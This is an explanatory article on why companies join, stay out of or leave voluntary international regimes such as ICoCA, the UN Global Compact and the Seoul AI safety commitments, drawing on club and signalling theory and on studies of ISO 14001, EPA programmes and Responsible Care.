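# Why companies join, stay out of or quit voluntary international regimes

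## What is a voluntary international regime for companies, and how does one enter and leave it?

A voluntary international regime is a set of rules with members in several countries that companies may join or leave without breaking a law. Such regimes cover the conduct of armed guards, labour conditions in factories, carbon emissions and, most recently, severe risks from artificial intelligence. Governments and international organisations often sponsor them because a treaty can take many years to negotiate and a national law usually applies only within that country. Some companies join early and pay to do so, some refuse, and some are never invited. A company that has signed may later resign publicly, or it may stay on the list for years and do nothing. Scholars explain these choices mainly by arguing that members get something outsiders cannot have, and that customers, investors or governments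 can infer something about a company's conduct from its signature.

A company that joins a voluntary international regime accepts rules that other companies have also accepted and that it cannot change by itself. The regime's standard is what it requires of its members. A treaty, by contrast, is an agreement between states, and a company cannot become a party to one. A national law applies to every company within its reach, whether or not the company agreed to it, and courts or regulators can punish a breach. A company writes its own policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement.

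### Three regimes

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) oversees a human rights code for private security companies, which guard mines, ships, aid operations and diplomats. The code dates from 2010, and the Swiss government's *10 years of the International Code of Conduct* describes Switzerland as influential in creating it. Companies, civil society organisations and governments founded the association in Geneva on 20 September 2013, and each group fills four of the twelve board seats under ICoCA's *The Articles of Association*. According to ICoCA's *Factsheet for Private Security Companies* (2020), a company can join as an Affiliate, which has no vote and needs no certification, or as a Member, which must obtain certification within a few years. For certification, an outside body first audits the company against a recognised security standard, and ICoCA then decides whether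 the company's policies and systems fit the code.

ICoCA also collects a yearly self-assessment from every company, handles complaints and sometimes visits sites. ICoCA's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) describes a visit in December 2024 to the North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, where UN rapporteurs had alleged human rights violations. The visitors found no evidence that the certified company guarding the mine had broken the code, but they did not review the public security forces there.

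The United Nations launched the UN Global Compact in 2000. It has more than 20,000 companies, according to its *Business application handbook*, and is far larger and far looser than ICoCA. A chief executive signs a letter committing the company to Ten Principles on human rights, labour, the environment and anti-corruption. The company must then make a financial contribution and publish a report, the Communication on Progress, every year. Nobody verifies the conduct behind the report. The Compact fits the definition above because a company applies, makes a promise, has to report and can lose its place. The UN Global Compact's *Frequently Asked Questions*, however, reject the labels "code of conduct" and "formal membership organization" and compare the Compact to "a guide dog".

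On 21 May 2024 the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen AI developers had agreed to them, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to assess severe risks from its most capable models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and in extreme cases not to develop or deploy a model. Each also promised to publish a safety framework, a policy it writes itself on how it will assess and limit such risks, before the next summit in France in February 2025. The archived text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains no fee, monitor, penalty or procedure for leaving.

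| | ICoCA | UN Global Compact | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who founded it | Security companies, civil society organisations and governments, 2013 | United Nations, 2000 | Governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea, 2024 |
| Who may join | Private security companies of any size; governments and civil society organisations join separately | Almost any company; exclusions cover UN sanctions, the UN's list of ineligible vendors, landmines, cluster bombs and tobacco | No admission rule; the UK government publishes the list of developers that agreed |
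| What joining costs | A one-off fee and annual dues that rise with revenue; Members also need outside certification | An annual contribution that depends on revenue | No fee |
| What a company must report | An annual self-assessment to ICoCA | An annual public Communication on Progress | A published safety framework, with public updates when the approach changes |
| Who checks | Outside certification bodies and ICoCA's staff and board | Compact staff check that the report arrives, not whether conduct is good | No designated monitor |
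| How membership ends | Withdrawal, missed certification, or termination by the board | Written withdrawal, or removal for missed reports, unpaid contributions or integrity breaches | No procedure |

### Club goods, free riders and exit costs

A club good is a benefit that members can share without using it up and that non-members can be prevented from using. A private swimming pool is an example. Until the pool gets crowded, one member can swim without leaving less for the others, and a locked gate keeps non-members out. A street lamp is not a club good, because people who never paid for it can still use its light.

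For a security company, the benefit of membership is mostly access to contracts. Governments require ICoCA status in bids for security work, according to ICoCA's *Private Security Companies*, and the association's factsheet adds the UN, the football federation FIFA and the shipping company Maersk to the clients that require or prefer it. A company that depends on such contracts is legally free to stay out, but in practice it has to join. The Global Compact offers less, chiefly the use of its logo and a place in its networks. Seoul signatories are listed on a government web page, and it is hard to identify anything else that the two governments could withhold from a company that hasn't signed.

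A free rider enjoys a benefit without helping to pay for it. If nine of the ten owners in a block of flats pay to mend the roof, the tenth stays just as dry. Companies can free ride in the same way on their shared industry reputation, the standing that all companies in a trade have in common. When most security companies behave well, the ones that spent nothing on training also find it easier to win clients. Reserving a benefit for members gives such outsiders a reason to join, but it doesn't stop a company from joining, displaying the logo and ignoring the promise. To prevent that, a regime needs somebody to check on its members, and the Compact and the Seoul commitments have nobody who does this.

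Exit cost is what a member loses by leaving. A security company that leaves ICoCA may lose the right to bid. A company that leaves the UN Global Compact loses the logo and may forfeit its contribution, and its public profile is marked "delisted" with a reason. Before it can return, its chief executive has to write to the UN Secretary-General explaining the removal and what the company has since put right. The exit cost is probably lower than it looks on paper, because the Compact's *Delisted Participants* contains more than 19,000 names, and one more is unlikely to embarrass anybody unless a journalist or competitor looks for it.

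### Five conditions behind one list

A membership list shows which companies belong to a regime, but companies may be absent from it for quite different reasons.

A company may be absent from a regime because it was never invited. This matters little for the Compact, where nearly any company can apply and only those in the excluded trades cannot. It matters a great deal for the Seoul commitments, because the two governments approached developers and then announced the result. MLex (2025) noticed that later names were added through an update to a UK government document. A developer's absence from that document is therefore weak evidence that it refused.

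A second company received an invitation and declined it. From outside it looks the same as the first, and neither the company nor the sponsor has much reason to publicise a refusal. A researcher needs a statement from somebody involved to establish that the company refused.

Some companies on the list are performing members, which do what they promised. Others are non-performing members, which are still listed although they do not. How easily an outsider can tell the two apart depends on what the regime asks for. The UN Global Compact labels a company "non-communicating" when its report is late, and its *Non-Communicating Participants* counted 4,715 such companies after the deadline of 31 July 2026. The label only covers reporting, so a company that mistreats its workers but files on time avoids it. For the Seoul commitments, outsiders have to do the counting themselves. In December 2025,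 ten months after the deadline, the list had twenty names, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found published safety policies from twelve companies.

The fifth possible status is former member. If a regime lists only current members, researchers have to compare old and new copies of the list to tell a former member from a company that never joined. The Compact is unusually open about departures, since it keeps a page for each participant that has left.

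### Four ways of going

A company can choose to resign from the UN Global Compact. An authorised representative must withdraw in writing and give the reasons, and the participant's profile then reads "Participant requested withdrawal". The UN Global Compact's *Company Information* shows this entry for the Global Impact Coalition, a Swiss business association that joined in April 2025. The Compact generally recommends that companies that withdrew because they could not uphold the Ten Principles wait at least three years before reapplying, which gives them a small incentive to cite another reason.

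Membership lapses, without anyone having to decide to end it, when a company fails to renew it or to meet a condition in time. ICoCA's *Transitional Membership Process* (2020) gives companies that join without a certificate two years to obtain one. A company that misses the deadline loses its status until it is certified. The time allowed has varied in practice. ICoCA's factsheet of the same year gives three years, and the certificate that ICoCA (2024) issued to NEC Security Services, a Ugandan company, runs for 28 months, from 30 August 2024 to 31 December 2026.

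The regime decides whether to expel a company. ICoCA's board can suspend a company or terminate its membership if it refuses to correct a breach of the code or leaves its dues unpaid for sixty days after a notice. The UN Global Compact expels companies mostly for failing to report. Under the timetable in its *Communication on Progress* (2026), a company that misses the July deadline has until 31 December to file, and the Compact delists it the next day if it still has not filed. The Compact uses "delisting" for every removal, including those the participant requests, so a count of delistings mixes expulsions with resignations. An expulsion can also be a resignation in effect, because a company that has lost interest can stop answering emails and wait to be delisted, which takes less effort than writing a letter of withdrawal.

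A regime can also end, which removes every member at once. Two thirds of the members voting in each of ICoCA's three groups can dissolve the association, and Swiss law dissolves it automatically if it becomes insolvent. Its reserve fell from about 502,000 to 236,000 Swiss francs during 2024, which makes insolvency a little less remote. The Seoul commitments have no end date and no body that could go bankrupt, but they could fall out of use without anybody announcing it.

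Mergers fit none of these. When one member buys another, or a parent company combines its subsidiaries' memberships with its own, a name disappears from the member list even though no company has rejected the rules.

### Measuring churn

Membership churn is the flow of companies into and out of a regime over a period. Write M₀ for the number of members at the start of a year, M₁ for the number at the end, J for those that joined in between and L for those that left. Then

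M₁ = M₀ + J − L, and so L = M₀ + J − M₁.

The rearranged form is the useful one, because regimes like to announce their joiners and their totals and are quieter about departures.

Suppose a regime starts the year with 200 members. During the year 40 of them leave and 60 new companies join, so it ends with 220 members and the secretariat can report growth of 10 percent. It could report the same growth if 20 companies had joined and none had left, so the growth rate doesn't show how many members left. If a fifth of the members leave each year, each equally likely to go, and enough new companies join to keep growth at 10 percent, the regime will have about 322 members after five years, but only about 66 of the original 200 will remain.

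The *2023-2024 Annual Report* of ICoCA (2024) counted 157 companies. A year later ICoCA had 177, after 34 had joined, so the formula gives 14 departures, including Affiliates. ICoCA recorded no terminations for 2025, which suggests that most of the 14 resigned, lapsed or merged.

Counts of expulsions leave out companies that withdraw by letter. For example, the UN Global Compact (2015) announced that 729 companies had joined in the second half of 2014 and 372 had been expelled, but the second figure doesn't include those that withdrew. Rule changes also make it harder to compare years. In 2014 the Compact expelled a company only after it had missed reports for two consecutive years, whereas today five months of silence after the deadline are enough. The number of leavers in a given year can therefore rise without any change in how companies behave.

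## What does a company gain by joining a club instead of acting alone?

According to club theory, a company that joins a well-known club gains the use of a name that many customers, investors and regulators recognise. These outsiders cannot see most of what happens inside a company, so good conduct by itself earns it little. A security company can train its guards properly without joining ICoCA, and a factory can cut its pollution without applying for a certificate, but only members may use a club's name. Acting alone is often cheaper, because the company pays no dues, and it lets the company change its policy whenever it likes.

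The economist James Buchanan set out the theory of clubs in 1965 to explain how people share facilities such as swimming pools. Each new member lowers everyone else's share of the bill, but eventually the pool gets so crowded that the inconvenience of adding another member outweighs the savings.

In *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006), the political scientists Prakash and Potoski applied this to voluntary environmental programmes, which they call "green clubs". Members of a swimming club pay for a pool that they use themselves, whereas green club members contribute mainly by changing how they operate, and much of the benefit goes to outsiders, such as neighbours who breathe cleaner air. In return, the members get a shared reputation, which is a club good.

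*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash, 2013) gives reasons why a company usually has less success building the same reputation alone. Outsiders know that a company can drop its own policy, but a single member can't change a club's rules as easily. Members also share the cost of making the club's name known. Potoski and Prakash compare this to a language, which is more worth learning the more people speak it. The comparison has a limit, because a club that every company has joined no longer distinguishes any of them.

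Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, count as a gain from membership only what a company receives beyond what the same actions would have earned it alone. This excludes some of the benefits that companies advertise. For example, a factory that saves money by wasting less fuel could have done so without a certificate.

How much a club can offer its members depends on what it can withhold from outsiders. A club of states can withhold a lot. *The strength of weakness pseudo clubs in the climate regime* (2020) describes William Nordhaus's proposal for a climate club whose members would tax all imports from countries outside it. A club of companies cannot tax imports, but it can withhold its logo. Sometimes governments and large clients add to this by giving contracts only to members, as with ICoCA.

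### Strictness and enforcement

A club's founders must decide how much to demand of members and how firmly to enforce those demands. Prakash and Potoski call the means of enforcement "swords" and distinguish between outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions.

A club with a strict standard and strong enforcement gives its members a valuable reputation, but few companies can meet its requirements. Full membership of ICoCA is fairly close to this. If the standard is strict but enforcement is weak, a company can join without doing the required work, and membership loses its value once outsiders find out. *Covenants with weak swords*, a companion study by Potoski and Prakash, puts ISO 14001 in the weakly enforced group. ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a site manages its environmental effects. Auditors check certified sites, but there seems to be no penalty for members that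 fall short.

A club can also strictly enforce an easy rule, as the UN Global Compact does with its annual reporting requirement. According to Berliner and Prakash's *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, the Compact relies mostly on norms and learning to get members to follow its Ten Principles. If a club's rules are both lenient and unenforced, members have to do almost nothing, so an informed customer has no reason to pay for the club's name.

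Stricter clubs are not always better for the public, because their total effect depends on both how many companies join and how much each one changes. Fifty companies that each cut 20 tonnes of pollution achieve less than a thousand that each cut two. A very strict club may also attract only companies that already met the standard, in which case membership changes nothing. Some clubs try to avoid choosing between strict standards and wide membership by offering levels. The American green building programme LEED has four, from Certified to Platinum, and ICoCA has a simpler version, with Affiliates and Members.

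### The van 't Veld and Kotchen model

The economists van 't Veld and Kotchen turned the theory into a small mathematical model in *Green Clubs* (2010). In the model, N identical companies each make one unit of a product, and N identical buyers each buy one. A company can produce in the ordinary way (θ = 0) or in a greener way, with a higher θ meaning greener production. In a club, θ is also the standard that every member must meet.

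Four quantities then decide who joins:

- **The premium, f(θ).** Buyers will pay this much extra for a greener product, because it is healthier or makes them feel better. A higher standard raises the premium, but by less and less.
- **The cost of compliance, αθ.** Each further unit of greenness costs the company the same amount, α.
- **The membership fee, c(n).** The n members share the cost of running the club equally. The fee falls at first, as more members share the fixed costs, and rises later, as a larger club becomes harder to run and monitor.
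- **The public benefit, g(nθ).** Everybody enjoys the cleaner environment that the members produce together, including people who never buy the greener product.

Buyers cannot see how a company makes its product, and they don't believe a company that merely describes itself as green. A company that goes green alone therefore pays αθ and receives no premium, so without a club every company chooses θ = 0. If a club certifies its members and buyers trust it, each member gains

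f(θ) − αθ − c(n).

The model starts from a club that catches every cheat and has open access, meaning that any company that meets the standard may join. Companies keep joining as long as this gain is positive. Each newcomer eventually pushes up the fee for all, and entry stops when nothing is left:

f(θ) − αθ = c(n).

Because membership is open, companies keep joining until the last one to join is no better off than if it had stayed out. All companies are identical, so the same is true of every other member.

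Whether the club is still worth having depends on the public benefit. Van 't Veld and Kotchen write social welfare as

W = n[f(θ) − αθ − c(n)] + Nβg(nθ).

The bracketed term is the private gain per member. The last term is the public benefit summed over all N buyers, where β is how much they care about it. Under open access, the bracketed term is zero and only the public benefit remains.

An open club ends up the right size only by luck. A company deciding whether to join ignores the higher fee that its arrival imposes on other members, which tends to make the club too large. Buyers ignore the public benefit when they decide what to pay, since they will breathe the cleaner air either way, and this tends to make the club too small.

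### An invented example

As an invented example, suppose the premium is 40, compliance costs 20, and each of the club's n members pays a fee of c(n) = 400/n + n/10. Members split the club's fixed costs of 400 equally, and the n/10 term adds 0.1 to everyone's fee for each extra member.

| Members | Fee for each | Gain for each | Gain for all members together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.0 | −21.0 | −210 |
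| 23 | 19.7 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 63 | 12.6 | 7.4 | 463 |
| 100 | 14.0 | 6.0 | 600 |
| 177 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 200 | 22.0 | −2.0 | −400 |

Each company still loses a little with 22 members but gains a little with 23, so the critical mass is about 23. A club that starts with ten members loses them unless somebody covers the shortfall of 210, but one that reaches 23 grows without help. A sponsor therefore has good reason to sign up a large first group at once or to pay the early costs itself.

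The members would prefer a club of about 63 companies, where the fee is lowest. Their combined gain is highest at 100, because the 64th company gains more by joining than the others lose, but the existing members have no reason to count the newcomer's gain. If any company can join, the club grows to about 177. With the standard held fixed, that size is best for society only if each member's compliance is worth about 15.5 to the public. The club is too large if compliance is worth less than that and too small if it is worth more.

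If the premium falls to 34, perhaps because buyers have lost interest, membership shrinks to 100 and stops there, because each departure also lowers the fee for the remaining members. The critical mass rises from 23 to 40, so the same club would be harder to found than before.

As the premium falls further, the club loses members faster. It has 80 members at a premium of 33 and 63 at about 32.65. The fee is lowest at 63 members, so any further fall in the premium leaves every member with a loss. Below that size, each exit raises the fee for the rest and can trigger more exits. At a premium of 30, each member has only 10 left after compliance to pay a fee that is never below 12.6, so membership loses money at any club size and the club collapses. A regime can therefore lose members slowly for years and then lose all the rest after one more small fall in the premium.

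The strictness of the standard also matters, and a membership count alone doesn't show it. Suppose the premium follows f(θ) = 40√θ and α is 20, which gives the numbers above at θ = 1. A standard a quarter as strict earns a premium of 20 and costs 5, while one 2.25 times as strict earns 60 and costs 45. Both leave 15 to cover the fee, so both attract about 115 members, but the stricter club produces nine times as much public benefit, measured by nθ.

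Different sponsors would also choose different combinations of standard and membership. An industry association that can limit entry chooses a standard of θ = 1 and 63 members, because that maximises the gain per member. An environmental group that wants to maximise nθ, the number of members times the standard, chooses a standard almost twice as strict, and about 140 companies join. In van 't Veld and Kotchen's model, a government that cannot tax, subsidise or turn away members makes the same choice as the environmental group. Open access eliminates the private gain whatever standard the government sets, so the government maximises the public gain.

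### When members can cheat

So far the club has caught every cheat. Suppose instead that it catches a cheating member with probability q each year and expels it for good. Cheating saves the whole cost of compliance, αθ. Let δ be what a company would pay today for one unit of profit next year. Van 't Veld and Kotchen show that members stay honest only if membership, after all costs, brings each of them at least

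(1 − δ)(1 − q)/q × αθ

a year. Expulsion frightens a company only if membership is worth something to it.

In the invented example, suppose δ is 0.9 and the club catches one cheat in four, at no extra cost. Each member must then gain at least 0.3 × 20 = 6 a year to stay honest, and the largest club that offers this much has 100 members. If the club catches only one cheat in five, the necessary gain rises to 8. No club size offers that much, because the gain peaks at 7.4, with 63 members. At the open-access size of 177, the gain is zero, so a company risks nothing by cheating unless the club is certain to catch it.

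Publicising expulsions helps a club. When buyers see a club start to expel cheats, they stop paying for its label. Outside companies can foresee this, so they don't join a club that is already as large as it can be without its members cheating. When expulsions are secret, companies have no such reason to hold back, so buyers who understand this will trust an open club only if its checks are perfect. Van 't Veld and Kotchen conclude that governments and industry associations can both benefit from publicising how they punish cheats.

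### Staying after the gain has gone

Leaving is free in the model as described up to here. In practice a member faces an exit cost, which can include equipment and training that it bought only to meet the standard. It will therefore put up with some loss. If e is the exit cost spread over the years, a member stays as long as

f(θ) − αθ − c(n) ≥ −e.

The collapsed club had 177 members when the premium was 40. If the premium is 30 and e is 5, companies leave until about 115 remain. Those 115 stay although each loses 5 a year, and no outsider would join. Two regimes with the same benefits and rules can therefore have very different memberships simply because one of them was attractive in the past.

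A member in this position can also stay on the list and stop complying. At 115 members, when the fee is 15, an honest member loses 5, while one that secretly avoids the 20 that compliance costs gains 15 until it is caught. High exit costs discourage members from leaving, but without enforcement they do little to improve conduct and may lead members that would have resigned to stay without complying.

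Companies can also be put off joining a club that is hard to leave. A company may fear that the sponsor will tighten the rules once leaving has become hard, and Potoski and Prakash's 2013 review suggests that this fear is strongest when campaigning organisations run the club. One remedy is to require a supermajority for rule changes. The International Organization for Standardization, which publishes ISO 14001, cannot change a standard unless three quarters of its voting members approve. Such requirements also reassure outsiders, because they make it harder for an industry to weaken a standard that has earned a good name.

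### Does joining change what companies do?

In their 2005 study, Potoski and Prakash tested whether ISO 14001 makes American factories obey clean-air law more often. Certification requires a site to review its environmental practices, assign responsibilities and set up a system for correcting problems. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. The audit might also uncover violations that regulators could punish.

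The study covered 3,709 facilities that emitted enough air pollution to need close regulation. Of these, 151 held a certificate by December 2001. For each facility, Potoski and Prakash calculated the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed it as breaking the rules.

Simply comparing certified facilities with uncertified ones would mislead, because companies choose whether to join. A factory that was already well managed might both seek a certificate and obey the law, so its compliance would not be evidence that certification works. A factory in trouble might also join to improve its standing. Potoski and Prakash therefore first estimated how likely each facility was to join, given its size, past violations, inspections, emissions, neighbourhood and state regulations. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, correcting for unobserved factors that affect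 both joining and compliance.

Potoski and Prakash found that certification reduced the time a facility spent in violation by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The uncorrected difference was much smaller, with certified facilities in violation 11.4 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent. Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from the statistical adjustments, which imply that the facilities that joined would otherwise have done considerably worse than average. That is possible, since facilities with a middling record were the most likely to join, while those that always or never complied were about equally unlikely to. But the result is only as reliable as the adjustments. One of their assumptions is that a factory's emissions affect whether it obeys the law only by affecting whether it joins. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that clean-air rules mostly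 prescribe equipment and paperwork instead of quantities, and they got similar results with other statistical methods. They had no data on which other voluntary programmes the facilities belonged to, so some of the improvement may be due to those.

The study is weaker evidence about why companies join. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers and nine regulators. All the regulators saw ISO 14001 as a sign of some commitment, but only one manager thought it was a signal to consumers. Another plant flew an ISO 14001 flag. Facilities were more likely to join if regulators had inspected them more often or if their neighbours were better educated, which fits the idea that companies join to impress an audience. Nobody measured the size of the reward.

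Other clubs have done worse than ISO 14001. According to the 2013 review, the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and the American ski industry's Sustainable Slopes programme had no discernible effect on their members' environmental performance. ISO 14001 does have outside audits, and Potoski and Prakash suspect that the audits explain its better record, although they could not show this with their data.

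### Larger rewards, fewer members

Coglianese and Nash (2008) found in *Government Clubs* that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) voluntary programmes with larger benefits had fewer members. We would expect the reverse if companies joined for the benefits.

The EPA's 33/50 programme of the early 1990s aimed to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. About 1,300 companies joined, each by writing a short letter promising to cut its releases of at least one of the chemicals by any amount. The EPA sent back a certificate of appreciation and didn't check whether the company kept its promise.

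The EPA's Performance Track programme, which began in 2000, required a 22-page application, an independently assessed management system, a clean legal record and a yearly report. EPA staff visited about a tenth of the members each year. In return, members got publicity, fewer routine inspections and some relief from paperwork, which the EPA valued at about $1,350 a year for the average facility. After eight years the programme had 548 members, roughly a tenth of the number of American sites with an ISO 14001 certificate.

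Project XL offered the most, since the EPA would waive regulations for a company that could show better results by other means. The chipmaker Intel avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year at one plant, which probably saved it millions of dollars. But an applicant had to reach an agreement with the EPA, state officials, local residents and environmental groups, which took 26 months on average, and then wait for a rule written for its site. An early proposal cost a company about $350,000. President Clinton had announced 50 agreements within a year, but reaching that number took five years.

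Coglianese and Nash attribute the pattern to the political risk the agency takes. An agency that praises a company or exempts it from a rule will look foolish if that company later causes a toxic spill. Environmental groups, members of Congress and the EPA's own inspector general all criticised Performance Track, and a common joke about Project XL was "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL". To protect itself, the agency demands more proof from applicants as the reward grows. For most companies, the cost of providing that proof rises faster than the value of the reward.

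In the model's terms, the EPA raised f(θ) but also added a large entry fee. The fee consisted of staff time and lawyers' bills, so it kept companies out without bringing the agency any money.

Because three programmes are a small sample, Coglianese and Nash also rated 29 EPA programmes for how hard they were to enter and how much they offered. No programme combined easy entry with high benefits, and those that were hardest to enter had fewer members on average. The evidence is limited, however, because most programmes scored in the middle on both scales. The average membership of the easy programmes also depends heavily on a single programme about sun safety in schools, which had about 13,000 members, and the analysis does not control for how many organisations could have joined each programme. In the closest comparison, between two awards for air quality in schools with similar benefits,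 the easier one had 54 members and the harder one had 44.

A club with strict entry rules can still be large if it offers large rewards. Coglianese and Nash accept that a large enough reward would bring companies in, but doubt that the EPA could ever offer one. A government that buys security services can offer more, because if only members may bid, a company outside the club loses the entire contract.

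### Where the model fits badly

All companies in van 't Veld and Kotchen's model are identical, so it can predict how many will join but not which ones. In reality, companies that already come close to meeting the standard can comply cheaply, so they will tend to join first, and membership will change their conduct least. Large companies with famous names have more to lose from a scandal elsewhere in their industry, and Potoski and Prakash note that such companies often take the lead in founding a club.

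The model also has only one club, whereas timber companies can choose between the Forest Stewardship Council, which campaigning organisations support, and the industry's own Sustainable Forestry Initiative. A company that finds one standard too strict can get a label from the other club, and the public may not know the difference. A sponsor that tightens its rules may therefore lose members to the other club as well as to the group outside all clubs.

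The account is weakest on buyers. People who tell pollsters they would pay more for greener products often don't do so in the shop, and in many regimes consumers never see the label. The audience is instead governments, investors or large corporate clients, which may punish companies for staying out without rewarding them for joining. The formula still works if f(θ) stands for the penalty avoided. But staying out becomes more conspicuous as more companies join, so the gain from membership grows with the club, whereas in the model it eventually shrinks. The club may end up including almost the whole industry.

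Van 't Veld and Kotchen also exclude programmes in which a government sets no standard and only encourages companies to choose their own goals in return for good publicity. The Seoul commitments come close to this, because each developer writes its own safety framework. The list of signatories therefore can't certify a common standard θ, and a customer who learns that a developer has signed still has to read its framework to find out what it promised.

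## When does a signature tell outsiders anything about the company?

Outsiders can learn something from a company's signature only if companies that would keep the promise are more willing to sign than companies that would break it. Researchers have three main explanations of who signs.

Companies that behave well may join so that outsiders can tell them apart from the rest. If so, members should have had better records than non-members before joining. A whole industry may also join after a scandal to repair its shared reputation. Members should then mostly be large, well-known companies that do little business outside the industry, because they lose most when the public turns against it. Their own records could be good or bad. Or companies with poor records may join to look like everyone else or to help prevent a new law. Members should then have worse records than non-members.

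### An invented example of signalling

The economist Michael Spence published the theory of signalling in 1973, using the example of job applicants who study partly to show employers how able they are. A degree works as a signal only if less able people find it harder to get, and the same condition applies to a company's pledge.

Suppose a company gains 10 if outsiders think it is good and nothing if they think it is poor. Keeping the pledge costs a poor company 12 but a good one only 5, because the good one already does most of what the pledge requires. If the regime checks every member and removes any that cheats, a good company gains 5 by joining. A poor one would lose 2, so it stays out, and outsiders can assume that every member is good.

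This works only if the reward lies between the two costs. If a good name were worth 4, nobody would join. If it were worth 15, poor companies would join too and pay the 12. Outsiders could then no longer use the list to tell companies that find good conduct easy from those that find it hard, but they would still know that every member kept the pledge.

Now suppose the regime stops checking. Any company can sign the pledge and ignore it at a cost of 1, mostly staff time. As long as outsiders trust the label, a poor company gains 9 by doing this, so poor companies join. Outsiders eventually find out that many members are poor companies. If 40 percent of members are good and nobody can tell which, the label is worth 40 percent of 10, or 4.

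| | Good company | Poor company |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the pledge, label worth 10 | 5 | −2 |
| Ignores the pledge, label worth 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Keeps the pledge, label worth 4 | −1 | −8 |
| Ignores the pledge, label worth 4 | 3 | 3 |

A good company that keeps the pledge now loses 1. It can leave, or it can stop complying and gain 3. Poor companies also gain 3, so they stay. This problem, called adverse selection, starts to drive out honest members when fewer than half are good, because the label is then worth less than the 5 that compliance costs. If all the good companies leave, the label becomes worthless once outsiders notice, and the poor companies have no reason to stay either.

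The table also shows that good companies have a reason to cheat even when outsiders fully trust the label, because without checks they always save 4 by ignoring the pledge. A good company will keep its word only if it has some other reason to, such as a manager who cares or a client who inspects.

Imperfect checks can still keep poor companies out. If a cheat loses only the label, the regime must catch more than nine cheats in ten. If expulsion also brings bad publicity that costs the company 20, catching just over three in ten is enough.

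Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), list the conditions for membership in a regime to work as a signal. Joining must be too burdensome for companies with poor conduct but worth the burden for good companies. A credible party, usually an outside auditor, must certify compliance. Outsiders must also be able to reward or punish individual companies, for example by choosing whom to buy from. The UN Global Compact and the Seoul commitments have no outside auditor, so on this theory signing either is a weak signal at best.

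### When one company's accident hurts its rivals

A company may have good reason to join even if nobody will think better of it than of its rivals. Outsiders often judge a whole industry by its worst member. Barnett and King cite a study which found that when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more on the stock market than the company making the recall. Governments also sometimes treat an industry as a single unit. When the United States could not work out which companies had filled its toxic waste dumps, it charged all chemical producers a fee to pay for the cleanup.

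The best-studied case is the chemical industry after December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted the Responsible Care programme. Nash, who has studied such codes across American industries, finds that trade associations adopted them only where the public already thought an industry unsafe or untrustworthy.

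Companies can free ride on a shared reputation, so a company needs a reason to pay for repairing it. King and Lenox, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, argue that a company as large as DuPont has so much at stake that it gains from paying even if others don't. The association also made Responsible Care a condition of membership, so a company that refused to join the program would lose the association's other services, including lobbying.

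Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what procedures companies should have but not how much pollution they should cut. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox note that a company could meet this by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of King and Lenox's study the association had never expelled a company for failing to comply.

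### Who joined Responsible Care, and did they pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme using emissions reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 American chemical plants, which belonged to about 1,500 companies. They counted 130 companies as members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members were large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

To measure conduct, King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. Because big plants emit more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make than others, they estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount. A company's score was the average for its plants, weighted by size. To measure how well known the companies were, King and Lenox asked business students which names and brands they recognised.

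Members in 1990 were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than other companies, as would be expected if companies join to repair a shared reputation. They also worked in dirtier parts of the industry and polluted more than similar companies did, which is consistent with joining to shield themselves from blame. King and Lenox suggest that a company at high risk of an accident or lawsuit may value membership as a kind of insurance, because it could then argue that it had followed accepted practice.

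The evidence that members joined for cover is the weaker of the two. Over the whole period from 1990 to 1996, membership had a correlation of only 0.08 with a company's pollution score, compared with 0.30 with its size and 0.27 with how well known it was. The 1990 members also hadn't chosen Responsible Care separately, because they already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the programme. Their pollution may therefore show which companies join trade associations rather than which ones sign pledges.

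Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence, because they knew what they were signing. They too polluted more than similar non-members, although the difference was smaller. The companies that left also polluted more than similar non-members, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies to join or of clean ones to leave. The programme's first six years did not follow the invented example, in which good companies leave once the label loses its value.

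King and Lenox also measured how fast companies improved. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Before 1990, companies in the association had improved at about the same rate as the rest. After 1990, non-members sped up by about 11 percentage points a year and members by only about 2. The programme may have put pressure on non-members by turning the attention of campaigners and regulators to them.

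Members also improved more slowly than similar companies. But when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left during the period. So it is much safer to say that membership did not speed up improvement than that it slowed it down. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The data cover only toxic emissions, so they can't show whether members had fewer accidents or treated their neighbours better.

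### Does the threat of expulsion keep bad companies out?

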